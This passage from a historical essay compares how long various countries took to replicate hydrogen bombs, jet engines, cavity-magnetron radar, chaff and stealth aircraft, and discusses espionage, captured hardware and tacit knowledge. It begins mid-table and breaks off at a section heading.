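| France | January 1966 | April 1967 | 24 August 1968 | 2 years 7 months | 15 years 10 months |

The Soviet date causes the most confusion, because the first Soviet hydrogen bomb had only one stage. This bomb, which its designers called the Layer Cake, was tested on 12 August 1953, nine months after the first American test, and had a yield of about 400 kilotons. *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008) uses the 1953 date, and so gives the Soviet Union four years to get from its first atomic bomb to its first hydrogen bomb. With the two-stage test of November 1955, the interval is six years and three months. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990) compares bombs of the same kind, and so corrects the Soviet lag behind the United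 States from the usual figure of ten months to three years.

The Soviet Union would be ahead if the standard were dropping a hydrogen bomb from an aircraft. Goncharov points out in *The Race Accelerates* that it dropped its 1955 bombs from aircraft, while the United States did not drop a hydrogen bomb from one until 1956. Goncharov helped design the two-stage bomb and wrote from Russian archives.

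Britain announced a success on 15 May 1957, and Billaud and Journé count that test as its first. But the yield was disappointing, and the government kept the figure secret until 1993. RUSI's *A Very British Nuclear Conspiracy* blames the announcement on a rush to celebrate unconfirmed results and finds no deliberate lie. Atomic Archive dates the first successful test to 8 November 1957, with a yield of 1.8 megatons. Even that date may be too early. In 1992, London Review of Books' *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff* argued that none of Britain's four tests in 1957 was a hydrogen bomb in the modern sense, although it acknowledged that official secrecy might have led to mistakes in its account.

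For China, the choice of test matters less. *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang, 2024) reports that many Chinese experts count a two-stage test on 28 December 1966 as the country's first hydrogen bomb test. The designers deliberately kept its yield low, at 122 kilotons, compared with 3.3 megatons for the test in June 1967. Using the earlier date would shorten the Chinese lag by about six months.

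### What Fuchs gave away

Soviet interest began in October 1945, when The Times of London reported Mark Oliphant as saying that a bomb a hundred times more powerful than those dropped on Japan was now possible. The report unnerved the heads of the Soviet project, according to Physics Today (1996), although nobody knew how to build such a bomb. Spies sent more reports, and in 1948 Fuchs, who had already passed on the design of the plutonium bomb, supplied theoretical papers on the "Super", the American hydrogen bomb design of the time. The Soviet government told its physicists to check whether such a weapon was feasible. By Goncharov's account, it decided to build one only after President Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the United States would continue its own work. The Soviet resolution came 26 days later.

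Both governments had therefore committed themselves to the Super, a design that did not work. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) describes a secret history written in May 1952 by Hans Bethe, the wartime head of theory at Los Alamos. Within months of Truman's announcement, calculations by Ulam and others had undermined every important assumption in the 1946 plans, the ones Fuchs knew. Bethe concluded that if the Soviets had followed Fuchs, they must have failed in the same way, and that Americans could only be happy about the Soviets' wasted effort. Teller disagreed. He thought the early ideas could have led to the right one, and he feared that Fuchs had passed on an essential ingredient of it.

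The Russian archives show that each of them was partly right. Fuchs did pass on the ingredient, as Holloway notes, though he told the FBI that he had not. But Soviet physicists never analysed the scheme that contained it, which they had set aside as a backup. They had no particular reason to analyse it, since Teller and Ulam didn't see the ingredient's importance until 1951 either. The Soviets kept working on their own version of the Super until December 1953, three years after the Americans had lost faith in theirs.

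The total Soviet lag was also three years. Teller and Ulam's joint report is dated 9 March 1951, and the Soviets had the same idea in March or April 1954. Each country then took about 20 months to test a bomb. The lag can't simply be blamed on Fuchs, because a separate Soviet group was making real progress on the Layer Cake, and its work meant that the special fuel was ready when the Soviets came up with the two-stage idea. Goncharov also thinks that stolen information helped Soviet ideas catch up with American ones by 1950. Still, the Super papers seem to have been nearly useless as a guide to building a hydrogen bomb, and possibly harmful. Their main effect was to make the Soviet leadership take the subject seriously.

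### Did the fallout give the Soviets the idea?

Hirsch and Mathews proposed another source. The first American test scattered radioactive debris around the world, and they argued that a competent laboratory could work out from a sample what had happened inside the bomb. Bethe told them he would expect the Soviets to need about three years to study the debris and build their own bomb. Vannevar Bush, who had urged the government to postpone the test, testified in 1954 that he was sure it had helped the Soviets. He had seen how much American scientists learned about the first Soviet atomic bomb from its debris. But Bethe admitted that he couldn't prove the theory, and Hirsch and Mathews said only that the information was available to the Soviets.

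The evidence that came out later is mostly against them. De Geer (1991), in *The radioactive signature of the hydrogen bomb*, argued that the clue they had in mind would not have been enough without another. *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands* (Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues, 1955), a later declassified report from Kurchatov's laboratory, states that Soviet scientists caught debris from the November 1952 test only in March 1953, and then only a trace. Their first systematic study ran from March to June 1954, during a new series of American tests. Aircraft flew 390,000 kilometres over the Soviet Union and China to collect the samples, which were about a hundred times weaker than the scientists had expected.

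Kurchatov's chemists concluded that the American bombs of 1954 resembled the Layer Cake, but those bombs had two stages. Kurchatov knew about two-stage bombs when he approved the report in February 1955, because two months earlier he had chaired the meeting that decided to build one. The chemists were trying to establish what the bombs contained and whether fusion had taken place, and had not been asked how many stages there were. Still, a laboratory that saw a Layer Cake in the 1954 samples is unlikely to have discovered the two-stage idea in the far weaker sample of 1953.

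The Soviets did learn that the 1952 test had happened, but they misread what had been tested. On 2 December Beria wrote to Kurchatov that the Americans had apparently tested a device of the Layer Cake type, and ordered every effort to finish the Soviet one. The American bomb had two stages and the Layer Cake only one, so the news made the Soviets work harder on a different design. The Layer Cake's success in August 1953 then led the government to order a larger version, which Andrei Sakharov had promised too soon. Goncharov says that this distracted the theorists further.

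A much larger American explosion on 1 March 1954 was more useful to the Soviet physicists, because it convinced them that an effective method existed and that the Americans had found it. By then they had proved that the Super could not work and had little hope of enlarging the Layer Cake. In Goncharov's words, "the only thing left was a two-stage scheme". Sakharov had suggested the general idea in 1949, and he and Zeldovich had sketched such a bomb in January 1954, but they had not seen how to make it work, and the theorists had little enthusiasm for it. The physicists found the missing step within weeks of the American test.

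This closely resembles the point in the four-route search where three routes have failed, so news of success proves that the fourth is right. It is also good evidence that news can sometimes save time, though nobody can say how much it saved here, because the physicists were already turning to two-stage designs when the news came.

The weak point in this account is the thin record of those few weeks. Goncharov says the work went too fast for anyone to write papers recording who had thought of what, and the only relevant document from the period, a progress report from August 1954, credits a team. He was also defending his own colleagues' achievement. So were Khariton and Smirnov, whose 1993 lecture, according to *Soviet scientists speak out*, rejected Western claims about the hydrogen bomb too. The debris report is harder to dismiss as self-serving, because it was top secret and not written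 for foreign readers. Together with Beria's letter, it makes independent discovery in 1954 much the more likely explanation.

Bethe made a stronger claim about Britain. British scientists told him in 1960 that they had got the idea from debris of the 1955 Soviet test, which the United States had shared only with them. If so, they took just under two years to turn it into the bomb of November 1957. But Churchill had committed Britain to the hydrogen bomb in 1954, and in January 1955, ten months before the Soviet test, he wrote to President Eisenhower that he and his experts were confident they had the secret. Churchill may have been too optimistic, or the debris may have confirmed what British scientists already suspected.

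### China

China tested its hydrogen bomb 32 months after its first atomic bomb, the shortest interval of the five. American officials told UPI that day that the test was "no surprise if true". But years later, Bethe still called it a puzzle he couldn't solve.

Zhang's account, which draws on Chinese memoirs and official histories, explains much of it. China began work on the hydrogen bomb in December 1960, almost four years before it had an atomic bomb. It set up a small theory group at a separate institute, so as not to distract the atomic bomb's designers, and the group grew to nearly 40 people. The hydrogen bomb took six and a half years from that start.

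The Chinese designers had very little information to work from. The Soviet Union promised help with nuclear weapons in 1957 but withdrew the offer in 1959. Liu Jie, the minister in charge, asked the head of the Soviet experts how a hydrogen bomb differed from an atomic one, but got no satisfactory answer. The designers somehow obtained an incomplete description of the Layer Cake and spent about a year on it before concluding that it would never lead to a true hydrogen bomb. They also explored something like the old Super, until computer simulations ruled it out. According to some accounts, Fuchs, by then out of prison, met a leading Chinese physicist in East Germany in July 1959 and may have shared his thoughts on hydrogen bombs. If he did, he may have helped lead a second country to pursue the same unworkable design.

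The designers also got special permission to borrow every issue of the New York Times and Pravda since 1945 from the Beijing library, and they read through them all. They found one relevant sentence, which attributed the hydrogen bomb to a brilliant idea of Edward Teller's but did not describe the idea. At most, they could have learned from it to look for a new principle instead of improving the bomb they had.

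In November 1964 Liu told Premier Zhou Enlai that a hydrogen bomb would probably take three to five years. Zhou thought five years was too long, and Mao thought even three was. In January 1965 the ministry merged its two groups of hydrogen bomb theorists, and in February it set a target of 1968. For months every approach failed. In September more than 50 researchers went to Shanghai to use a computer there, with orders to design a bigger version of the single-stage bomb. One calculation gave a yield of three megatons because a programmer had typed in a wrong number. The physicists saw from the error what a real hydrogen bomb would need, and by early November their leader, Yu Min, had worked out a two-stage design and calculations on the computer had confirmed it.

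The head of the theoretical division flew to Shanghai that month, and checked and approved the calculations. By 10 December the weapons academy had made the new design its main line of work and kept the single-stage bomb as a backup. The reduced test followed a year later. When the designers heard a rumour in January 1967 that France might test that year, they brought the full-size test forward from October to July, and finished in June.

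Chinese authors have an obvious reason to stress that China had no foreign help, and the Layer Cake material shows the claim isn't wholly true. But that material suggested the wrong approach, so it doesn't explain how quickly China developed the hydrogen bomb.

### The hint to France

France tested its first atomic bomb in February 1960, more than four years before China, but China was the first of the two to test a hydrogen bomb. The French defence ministry wanted ordinary atomic warheads quickly and refused to pay for hydrogen bomb research, even though France had known for years that hydrogen bombs worked. President de Gaulle changed his mind in 1965, when he realised that China was going to have a hydrogen bomb first. On 10 January 1966 he told the minister for research, Alain Peyrefitte, that he wanted a test by 1968 at the latest.

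Pierre Billaud, who directed the weapon-design laboratory at Limeil, near Paris, has said that his physicists knew at that point which reactions powered a hydrogen bomb and roughly how large, heavy and powerful the American weapons in Europe were. They also had far better computers than Los Alamos had in the 1940s. But they could not tell how to use this partial information, and they started with the same mistaken approach as everyone before them.

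Pressure from above did not help. In March 1966 the head of the weapons programme, under pressure himself, told Billaud that he should leave the laboratory. In April 1967 one of its engineers, Michel Carayol, proposed a two-stage bomb in a very short note. His design was the answer, but almost nobody noticed. Luc Dagens, who led the research group, told Billaud that it was bound to work, then carried on with his own designs. Billaud thought Carayol's design looked odd, and later greatly regretted it. In early September a meeting at Valduc, in Burgundy, scheduled three tests for the following summer, two of Dagens's designs and one of Carayol's.

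Two weeks later, on 19 September 1967, the French air attaché in London arrived in Paris with brief technical information from Sir William Cook, who had run Britain's hydrogen bomb research. Cook had been approaching the attaché at embassy parties and had told him that France should look for something simpler. The information included no drawings or calculations, but it led the programme's deputy head to declare at once that Carayol was right. Two days later the programme switched to Carayol's design. The first bomb worked on 24 August 1968, eleven months after the switch, and a second worked two weeks later.

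Billaud and Journé have almost no doubt that Cook had official approval, and that Britain hoped to bargain for entry to the Common Market, which de Gaulle was blocking. Billaud says that without Carayol's note, the French would have had trouble understanding Cook's tip and might have taken it for an attempt to mislead them. Beria had suspected the same of the MAUD report. Because the note and the tip agreed, each made the other more believable. The French still planned a third bomb in case Cook had deceived them, but never tested it.

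Billaud estimates that the tip saved one or two months. Carayol's design was already on the schedule, and Billaud expects that the preliminary calculations would soon have shown that Dagens's designs were inefficient. The designers would then have tried a small two-stage device before a large one, with the large ones ready to fire.

The estimate is a guess about events that never happened, from a man with a stake in the French achievement, but his reasoning is sound. France already planned to test all three candidates in the same summer. When candidates are tested in parallel, as in the search described earlier, a hint that rules some out saves money and effort but not much time.

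The hint would have saved the French more time if it had come earlier. In April 1967 it could have saved the five months during which Carayol's note went unused. In January 1966 it might have saved most of the 20 months before the French settled on a design, provided that they had understood and believed it. With factories, staff and computers already in place, the same few words could have saved anywhere from a month to more than a year and a half, depending on when they arrived.

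The French case also shows that a country can have the right idea before recognising it. In China, the idea came from the deputy director of the theoretical division, who briefed the whole group in person, and the academy adopted his design in about five weeks. In France, Carayol was reserved, wrote only a terse note and was on holiday when it was discussed, so the French took five months and needed a foreigner to confirm the answer.

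Even so, the two countries were almost equally quick once their leaders wanted the bomb, at 28 months for China and 31 for France. France finished later mostly because it decided later. More surprisingly, the United States took only 33 months from Truman's announcement, although it had no proof that a hydrogen bomb was possible and started with a design that didn't work. Teller had been thinking about the problem since 1942, and Los Alamos had more talented people working on it than any later country did, so the comparison probably understates how much it helped later countries to know that the bomb was possible. But if knowing that a thing can be done were half the work, as Wiener supposed, China and France should have beaten the American time by more than a few months.

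## Jet engines and radar copied with hardware in hand

Unlike the countries that built hydrogen bombs, which had the factories but lacked an idea, a follower that obtains a rival's machine knows that the machine works and can measure every part. It therefore starts with much of the design information, and most of the remaining time must go to gaining tacit knowledge and building industrial capacity. The remaining time has ranged from a few weeks to about twenty years.

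| Technology | Leader's first version | Follower gets one | Follower's first comparable version | Time from getting it | Replication lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cavity magnetron, Britain to US | June 1940 | Autumn 1940 | Late 1940 | Weeks | About 5 months |
| Cavity magnetron, Britain to Germany | June 1940 | February 1943 | May 1943 | 3 months | 2 years 11 months |
| Whittle jet engine, Britain to US | May 1941 (flight) | October 1941 | October 1942 (flight) | 1 year | 17 months |
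| Nene jet engine, Britain to Soviet Union | October 1944 | 1947 | About the end of 1948 | 18 months | About 4 years |
| B-29 bomber, US to Soviet Union | September 1942 | July 1944 | May 1947 | 2 years 10 months | 4 years 8 months |
| AL-31 jet engine, Russia to China | Mid-1980s (service) | 1992 | Early 2010s (service) | About 20 years | About 25 years |

### Whittle, von Ohain and General Electric

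A jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it, and uses part of the energy in the hot exhaust to drive the compressor. Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, applied for a British patent on such an engine in January 1930. The Air Ministry saw so little value in it that it did not keep the patent secret. Hans von Ohain, a physicist at Göttingen, started his own design a few years later. Both men ran their first engines in 1937. The aircraft maker Ernst Heinkel backed von Ohain, and a Heinkel aircraft made the first jet flight in August 1939, almost 21 months before Whittle's engine flew.

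Von Ohain said he had begun without knowing of Whittle's work. That is hard to prove, since anyone could read Whittle's patent, but he certainly didn't need a British secret. The idea was available to any good engineer who took it seriously. The hard part was making an engine that ran for more than a few hours without destroying itself.

The United States was behind both countries and caught up by asking Britain for help. In October 1941 an American bomber carried one of Whittle's engines across the Atlantic, along with drawings of a newer model and a few of his staff. The engine went to General Electric, which already made turbosuperchargers, whose turbines spin in the exhaust of a piston engine. The company therefore had experience with metal parts that turn fast at high temperatures. General Electric had its own version running in about six months, and two of these engines powered the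 first American jet flight in October 1942.

That is about as favourable as a transfer gets. The Americans had the engine, the drawings, people who had built the engine, a factory that already did related work, and Britain's full cooperation. Even so, their first jet aircraft was no faster than good propeller fighters. By January 1944 General Electric was running an engine with about three times the thrust of its first one, more than any British engine then produced.

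### The engines Britain sold to Stalin

In the spring of 1946 the Soviet Union ordered 20 Nene and Derwent engines, the best that Rolls-Royce made. Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair* describes the argument this caused in London. Britain was deep in debt and wanted Soviet timber, which it might lose by refusing. The Air Ministry wasn't worried, because Rolls-Royce was sure it could stay "several steps ahead" of any customer. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, warned that the Soviets might be making copies in as little as three to five years. The government approved the sale, and Britain eventually sent 55 engines, 25 Nenes and 30 Derwents.

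Bevin's warning was too mild. According to *Turbojet engines RD-500, RD-45*, the Soviet government secretly decided on 15 February 1947 to copy both engines. The first Derwent copy was being tested by 31 December, ten and a half months later. Nene copies were flying in the first MiG-15 fighters about 18 months after the first Nenes arrived. By 1950 Soviet factories were building more than 200 MiG-15s a month. In 1951 General Hoyt Vandenberg of the US Air Force told a secret Senate hearing that the copies were a marked improvement on the Nene and "superior to any jet engine we have today".

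By then the Soviets had workshops and people who had already faced the difficulties of building a jet engine, because they had manufactured copies of two German ones after the war. It is less clear how much documentation they had. The Polish Aviation Museum's *Klimow RD-500* reports that technical documentation came with the purchase, while *Turbojet engines RD-500, RD-45* credits Soviet intelligence with obtaining it. Both could be true, since a buyer would expect to receive manuals for running and servicing an engine, but not the drawings and recipes for making one.

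The Nene sale also influenced Washington's attempt in the early 1950s to stop Britain from exporting its Comet airliner. Washington feared the Soviets would get the Comet's newer Avon engine and copy that too. On May Day 1954, large Soviet jets flew over Red Square with engines of the same general type as the Avon but apparently more powerful. The Nene probably saved Soviet designers a few years on one generation of engine, but they seem to have built the next without a British or American engine to copy.

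### Alloys, tolerances and engine life

According to All-Aero's *Klimov RD-500* (2025), the Soviet engineers drew up metric drawings and analysed the Derwent's materials fairly quickly. They had more trouble with Nimonic 80, a British alloy that kept its strength when very hot. Their substitute withstood the heat but did not resist creep, the slow stretching of hot metal under load. A turbine blade spins thousands of times a minute very close to its casing, so a blade that stretches will eventually scrape the casing or snap. Fuel also burned unevenly in the first copies and cracked their combustion chambers. The Nene copy had metal problems too, which according to All-Aero's *Klimov VK-1 / RD-45 / Shenyang PF-1* (2025) forced the engineers to produce a slightly redesigned version with metal closer to the original.

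A laboratory could have a turbine blade to study and still be unable to make one. Chemical analysis gives the proportions of each metal in the alloy, but not the temperatures at which the maker melted, cast, heated and cooled it. Those temperatures determine how the crystals in the metal form, which largely decides how well it resists creep. A metallurgist can infer some of them from a microscope slide but has to find the rest by trial.

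Measuring parts has a similar limit. Suppose a hole in the specimen is 50.01 mm wide. The original drawing might have allowed anything from 50.00 to 50.02 mm, or from 49.95 to 50.05 mm, and the copier can't tell which from one hole. Measuring the same hole in 25 engines shows how accurately the leader's machinists worked, but not how much the hole could vary in size before the engine failed. A copier can reduce the risk by making every part as precisely as the specimen, but then it pays for precision in places where the designer didn't need it.

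Reliability is harder still. The Derwent ran for 125 hours between overhauls, and a copier can check that figure with a week of continuous running. Checking a low failure rate takes far longer. An engine that fails at random once every 1,000 hours on average has about a 5% chance of running for 3,000 hours without a failure, so a maker needs some 3,000 trouble-free hours to be 95% confident that its engine does better. To show that the engine fails less than once in 100,000 hours, the maker needs 300,000 trouble-free hours, which in practice means years of flying by a whole fleet, even if the maker has a perfect specimen to copy.

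### The Tu-4

The Soviet Tu-4 bomber was the most literal copy of the period. Three American B-29s made emergency landings in Siberia in 1944, the first in July, and the Soviet Union kept them. Stalin ordered a copy in June 1945, and the Tu-4 flew in May 1947. Soviet engineers took the aircraft apart piece by piece and reproduced even the ashtrays that American crews had added to the cockpit. Copying everything was sensible because the engineers couldn't yet tell which details mattered, and under Stalin they risked punishment for departing from the original.

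Even so, they could not copy everything. American aluminium sheet came in fractions of an inch and Soviet sheet in metric thicknesses, so for many parts the engineers had to choose between a sheet slightly too heavy and one slightly too weak. They also fitted Soviet engines and guns. The bomber was good, but by the time Soviet squadrons had it in numbers, jet fighters were about to make that kind of aircraft obsolete. In Korea, MiG-15s with copied Nene engines shot down or damaged B-29s almost every time they got past the escort.

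### Chinese turbofans

Modern fighters use turbofans, jet engines in which part of the air flows around the hot core instead of through it. Their cores run much hotter than the Nene's did. Makers of the best turbofans cast each turbine blade as a single crystal, because creep tends to begin where crystals meet.

China has had plenty of foreign jet engines to study. Rolls-Royce licensed its Spey turbofan to China in 1975, and China took until the early 2000s to build the engine entirely from Chinese-made parts. Russian AL-31 engines arrived with Su-27 fighters in 1992. China's own engine of that class, the WS-10, entered service in meaningful numbers only in the early 2010s, and it took most of that decade to become reliable enough for single-engine fighters.

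Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that modern weapons have become too complex to copy quickly. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, they explain why this last step matters. They write that even a 0.1% probability of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. If that is the chance on each flight, a fighter that flies 200 times a year has an 18% chance of engine failure within the year.

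China's progress on engines for its J-20 stealth fighter has been similarly slow. The J-20 flew first on Russian engines and then on Chinese WS-10s (Newdick, 2026, *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*). The version with Chinese engines made its public debut in 2021 (Li, 2026, *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A*). Its intended engine, the WS-15, has been in development since the 1990s. *Chinese J-20 Stealth Fighter Completes Key WS-15 Engine Flight* (Defense Magazine) lists the obstacles as single-crystal blades and other heat-resistant materials, cooling, and reliability under extreme conditions. Soviet engineers had much the same troubles with the Derwent, at lower temperatures.

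It is hard to say whether China has now solved them. In March 2023 an official of the state engine maker said that the WS-15 was ready for mass production (Kadidal and Narayanan, *Chinese WS-15 engine prepared for mass production*). In January 2026 the J-20's manufacturer released pictures of a J-20 that appeared to be flying with the engine, still in the yellow primer typical of an aircraft fresh from the factory (Army Recognition, *China’s J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines*, 2026). 19FortyFive's *The J-20 Stealth Fighter Spent Years Flying On Borrowed Engines* (2026) puts the WS-15's entry into service in 2026, with its reliability still to be proved. But the two upgraded J-20s that Newdick identified at an air show rehearsal in December 2026 still had WS-10s. Newdick suggests that either the WS-15 still has problems or the later WS-10s are good enough. Pictures of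 the engine in flight can't show how long its blades last or how many of them the factory has to throw away, and an author on the J-20 quoted by EurAsian Times (2026) says that the blades are particularly difficult to mass produce.

The American F-22 first flew in 1997 with engines of about the thrust that China wants from the WS-15. A J-20 prototype reportedly flew with two WS-15s in 2023, 26 years later. China had no specimen of the F-22's engine, so that gap doesn't show how long copying takes. The AL-31 is a better comparison with the Nene, and it took China roughly twenty years, while the Nene took the Soviets 18 months.

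The main reason is probably that the Nene was easier to copy. It had a simple compressor and needed frequent overhauls even when Rolls-Royce built it, so a copy made with mediocre metal was still useful. A modern turbofan leaves much less room for error. China also had less reason to hurry, because it could keep buying Russian engines, whereas Stalin could hardly expect Britain to go on supplying engines for his fighters.

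### Radar in the 1930s

Radar detects distant objects by sending out radio waves and picking up the echoes. The principle had been public since the 1880s, when Heinrich Hertz showed that radio waves reflect off objects. In 1904 another German, Christian Hülsmeyer, demonstrated a device that used it to prevent collisions between ships. Few people were interested until bombers became a serious threat. By the end of the 1930s Britain, Germany, the United States, the Soviet Union, France, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands were all working on radar, mostly unaware of one another's work.

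The British effort grew out of a request to check whether radio waves could serve as a "death ray". Robert Watson-Watt's group expected that they could not, but noticed that aircraft disturbed radio signals. On 26 February 1935, near Daventry, Watson-Watt detected an aircraft by its reflections. *The Cavity Magnetron designs which enabled WW 2 microwave radar* (Grant, 2024) treats this test as the start of British radar. The Germans deployed their first eight Freya early-warning sets in 1938 and later doubled their 60 km range, according to NSARC's *German WW2 Radar* (2009).

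Brow judges that the German sets were clearly better. They used shorter wavelengths, which made them more accurate, and they were mobile. Each side also knew very little about the other's radar. In the summer of 1939 the Germans sent an airship to listen for British radar. By one account in Brow's thesis, its receivers were tuned to short waves like Germany's own and missed the signals. By another, the Germans did detect the 12-metre waves, but the general in charge could not believe that anyone would use them for radar. Also in 1939, a German scientist sent the British a letter describing German radar through their naval attaché in Oslo, but the service ministries dismissed it as a plant.

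Britain still had the advantage when it mattered. Under Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding, radar stations reported their sightings to a single command system that sent fighters up only when and where raiders were coming. German units relied on their own radars and had no central control. Brow puts the British advantage at about nine months in 1940 and calls it more strategic than technological. If the Germans had captured a British early-warning set, they would have had a cruder machine than their own, without the organisation that made British radar valuable.

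### The cavity magnetron

Early radars used long waves because no transmitter could make short ones powerfully enough. A small aerial can focus short waves into a narrow beam, so they allow a sharp radar that fits inside an aircraft. The magnetron, a vacuum tube in which electrons whirl through a magnetic field, could produce short waves, but before the war most practical devices managed only about 10 watts, according to a lecture published by the IET, a British engineering institution. In February 1940 John Randall and Harry Boot, at Birmingham University, got far more power by cutting resonating cavities into a solid copper block. Engineers at the General Electric Company in Wembley, unrelated to the American firm, turned the laboratory apparatus into a light, sturdy device. Their first one worked on 29 June 1940, according to IMechE's *Radar and the development of the cavity magnetron*.

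Engineers elsewhere had come close to Britain's magnetron. *The Invention of the Cavity* (2001) includes a drawing of a four-cavity magnetron that an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories developed in 1934. Russian engineers had also designed one, and Yoji Ito developed similar devices independently in Japan. But in 1940 Britain had a version that produced thousands of times the usual power and could be made in quantity in a factory.

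That autumn a mission under Henry Tizard took a magnetron to the United States. *The magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age* (Brittain, 1985) recounts that the British had hesitated for fear that the design would leak from there to Germany. On 7 October engineers at Bell X-rayed the sample and found eight cavities, but the drawings showed six. Museo Edelpro's *The development of E1189 magnetron* takes this account from the memoirs of Edward Bowen, who had brought the magnetron over. Bowen telephoned Wembley, and Bell copied the object instead of the drawings. Bowen wrote half a century later and may have misremembered some details, but the mismatch shows one advantage of having a working specimen, since drawings can be wrong or out of date. Bell had copies within weeks, and by January 1941 a new laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was picking up echoes with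 a 10 cm radar on its roof.

### The set from Rotterdam

Britain wanted to use the magnetron in H2S, a radar that showed bomber crews a map of the ground below. But the magnetron was a solid copper block that was hard to destroy, so if bombers carried it over Germany, the enemy was bound to find one in a wreck eventually. For a time the British therefore also developed a version of H2S around the klystron, a less sensitive secret, and settled on the magnetron only in July 1942, according to Museo Edelpro's *Cavity magnetron*. The astronomer Bernard Lovell, who had worked on H2S, later calculated that "six vital months" were lost because of the belief in secrecy (*My paper on the story of the magnetron*).

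The fear of capture proved justified at the start of February 1943, when a Stirling bomber carrying an H2S set crashed near Rotterdam within days of the system's first use. Lovell told Web of Stories that a German engineer's report on the equipment, written that month, described the magnetron as a copy of a Russian patent. He was astonished to read this sixty years later. If the report was right, some German engineers could have known of the design before they saw a British magnetron, and nobody had acted on it.

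They now acted quickly. *The German Wartime Struggle to catch up with Allied Power Magnetron Technology* (Bauer, 2009) traces the response through the minutes of the committee set up to manage it, which first met on 22 February. The committee decided to build six exact copies of H2S, so that British and German parts would be interchangeable. By 19 May the electronics firm Telefunken had delivered four copies of the magnetron. In June the first complete set, made mostly of salvaged British parts, was running on top of an anti-aircraft tower in Berlin.

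After that, progress slowed. On a test flight the first set had a stated range of 6 km, though the engineers thought it should reach at least 20, and its high-voltage parts sparked in thin air. By October the fourth set was reaching 60 to 70 km, far more than the other, supposedly identical sets, and Bauer can only guess why. All the copies were operational by March 1944. Meanwhile, the Germans designed their own radar, the Berlin A, around the copied magnetron. It was half the size of H2S and weighed 60% less. About 35 had reached the forces by the middle of 1944, about 16 months after the crash. Bauer estimates that industry eventually built about 500, of which perhaps 100 were working when the war ended.

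### Why the Germans could not catch up

Germany copied the magnetron from the specimen in three months, but struggled with the rest of the radar. In 1936 it had concentrated on radars with wavelengths of half a metre or more and dropped research on shorter ones. Seven years later it had no reliable crystal detectors for the receivers. It also had hardly any instruments for testing short-wave equipment, and the specimen did not come with the ones its makers had used. In October 1943 the committee could find only two signal generators of the kind needed to measure a receiver's sensitivity.

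Materials were short as well. The British magnetron needed a strong permanent magnet, which required cobalt that Germany didn't have. Some copies flew with magnets from crashed British aircraft, and the Berlin A used an electromagnet instead. Skilled labour was so scarce that making one experimental valve could stop a production line for a day. In March 1944 the Luftwaffe agreed to release 150 engineers for radar work, and they had to learn the subject at weekends.

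Bombing also slowed production. By July 1943 the main supplier, Sanitas, was making ten magnetrons a week. A raid destroyed its works around the beginning of September, and Telefunken took over at five a month. Its output was the same in December, when the committee wanted 100.

The engineers also ran into the limits of measurement described above. Early in 1944 they recovered a later British set, almost undamaged, near Wiesbaden. It had a longer range and gave a clearer picture than the ones they had copied, but they could not tell why. One engineer proposed swapping its modules into a German set one at a time until the improvement appeared.

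Bauer blames the war, not a lack of ability, and the minutes largely support him, though bombing doesn't explain the lack of research from 1936 to 1943. A 1945 British report concluded that the Germans might have advanced far in this field with another twelve months. The Americans had started from the same device, but with unbombed factories, British help and the world's largest telephone laboratory. The two cases suggest that how fast a follower moves once it has a specimen depends mostly on what else it has.

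The captured set was more immediately useful for defence. German engineers learned from it which wavelength to listen for and built Naxos, a simple receiver that warned of H2S and showed where the signal was coming from. Such a receiver is much easier to build than the radar it detects. The German navy had five sets by May 1943, and Bauer thinks at least 2,000 Naxos-type sets were used.

### Chaff

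One radar secret was chaff, a cloud of foil strips, each half as long as the radar's wavelength, that returns an echo so strong that operators can't find the aircraft in it. The British called the strips Window and the Germans called them Düppel. Anyone who sees the strips on the ground understands the trick, and any foil mill can supply them, so the replication lag would be a few weeks at most.

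Both air forces therefore held back from using chaff, each trying to keep it secret from an enemy that already knew about it. The Germans had tested it since 1941 and had forbidden any mention of it, according to the Centre for German Communication and related Technology's *Düppel considerations*. The British feared that the Luftwaffe would use it against British radar, and the Germans feared the same of the RAF (RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*). In Britain the scientific adviser Frederick Lindemann warned that a copy could open the way to a new Blitz, and the air defence commands blocked the use of chaff (Wikipedia's *Chaff (countermeasure)*).

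The RAF finally dropped chaff over Hamburg on 24 July 1943, and German radar operators lost track of the bombers. Within months the Luftwaffe was dropping its own chaff over England. By then Britain was introducing radars that used the magnetron's short waves, and the Germans estimated that jamming one might take 25 times as much foil.

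## Stealth aircraft

A stealth aircraft reflects almost no radar signal back to the receiver. The United States first flew one in 1977, and about forty years passed before a rival had one in service, longer than followers took to copy any bomb, engine or radar.

### A Soviet theory and an American aircraft

An aircraft's radar cross-section measures how large an echo it returns. Radar detection range varies with the fourth root of the cross-section, so halving the cross-section shortens the range by only 16%, and cutting it by 90% shortens the range by 44%. According to Brow, most designers in the early 1970s therefore thought the subject was hardly worth their time. The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted to cut the range to a tenth. According to Westwick's *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (2021), that meant reducing the cross-section by a factor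 of 10,000.

An important part of the theory behind stealth came from the Soviet Union. In 1962 Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at the Defence Ministry's main radar institute, openly published a method for calculating how radar waves scatter, including from edges, which earlier theory had handled badly. American intelligence translated it in 1971. Lockheed Martin's *Denys Overholser* credits Overholser, a Lockheed engineer, with recognising in the mid-1970s that the method was useful and turning it into Echo 1, a program that predicted an aircraft's radar echo before anyone built the aircraft. Westwick thinks the rival firm Northrop made more use of the theory than Lockheed did.

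Echo 1 could model only simple shapes, so Lockheed designed its aircraft with flat facets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth* (1992) recounts a radar test of an early mock-up in which the screen stayed blank until a crow landed on the mock-up. The shape was so unstable that the aircraft needed computers to stay in the air. Kelly Johnson, who had founded the Skunk Works, Lockheed's secret design shop, said it would never fly.

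The Soviet Union thus had a key piece of theory years before the Americans read it. But the Americans had two decades of military spending on radar test ranges and scattering research, cheaper and faster computers, and two aircraft firms with staff who understood the equations.

### How the secret came out

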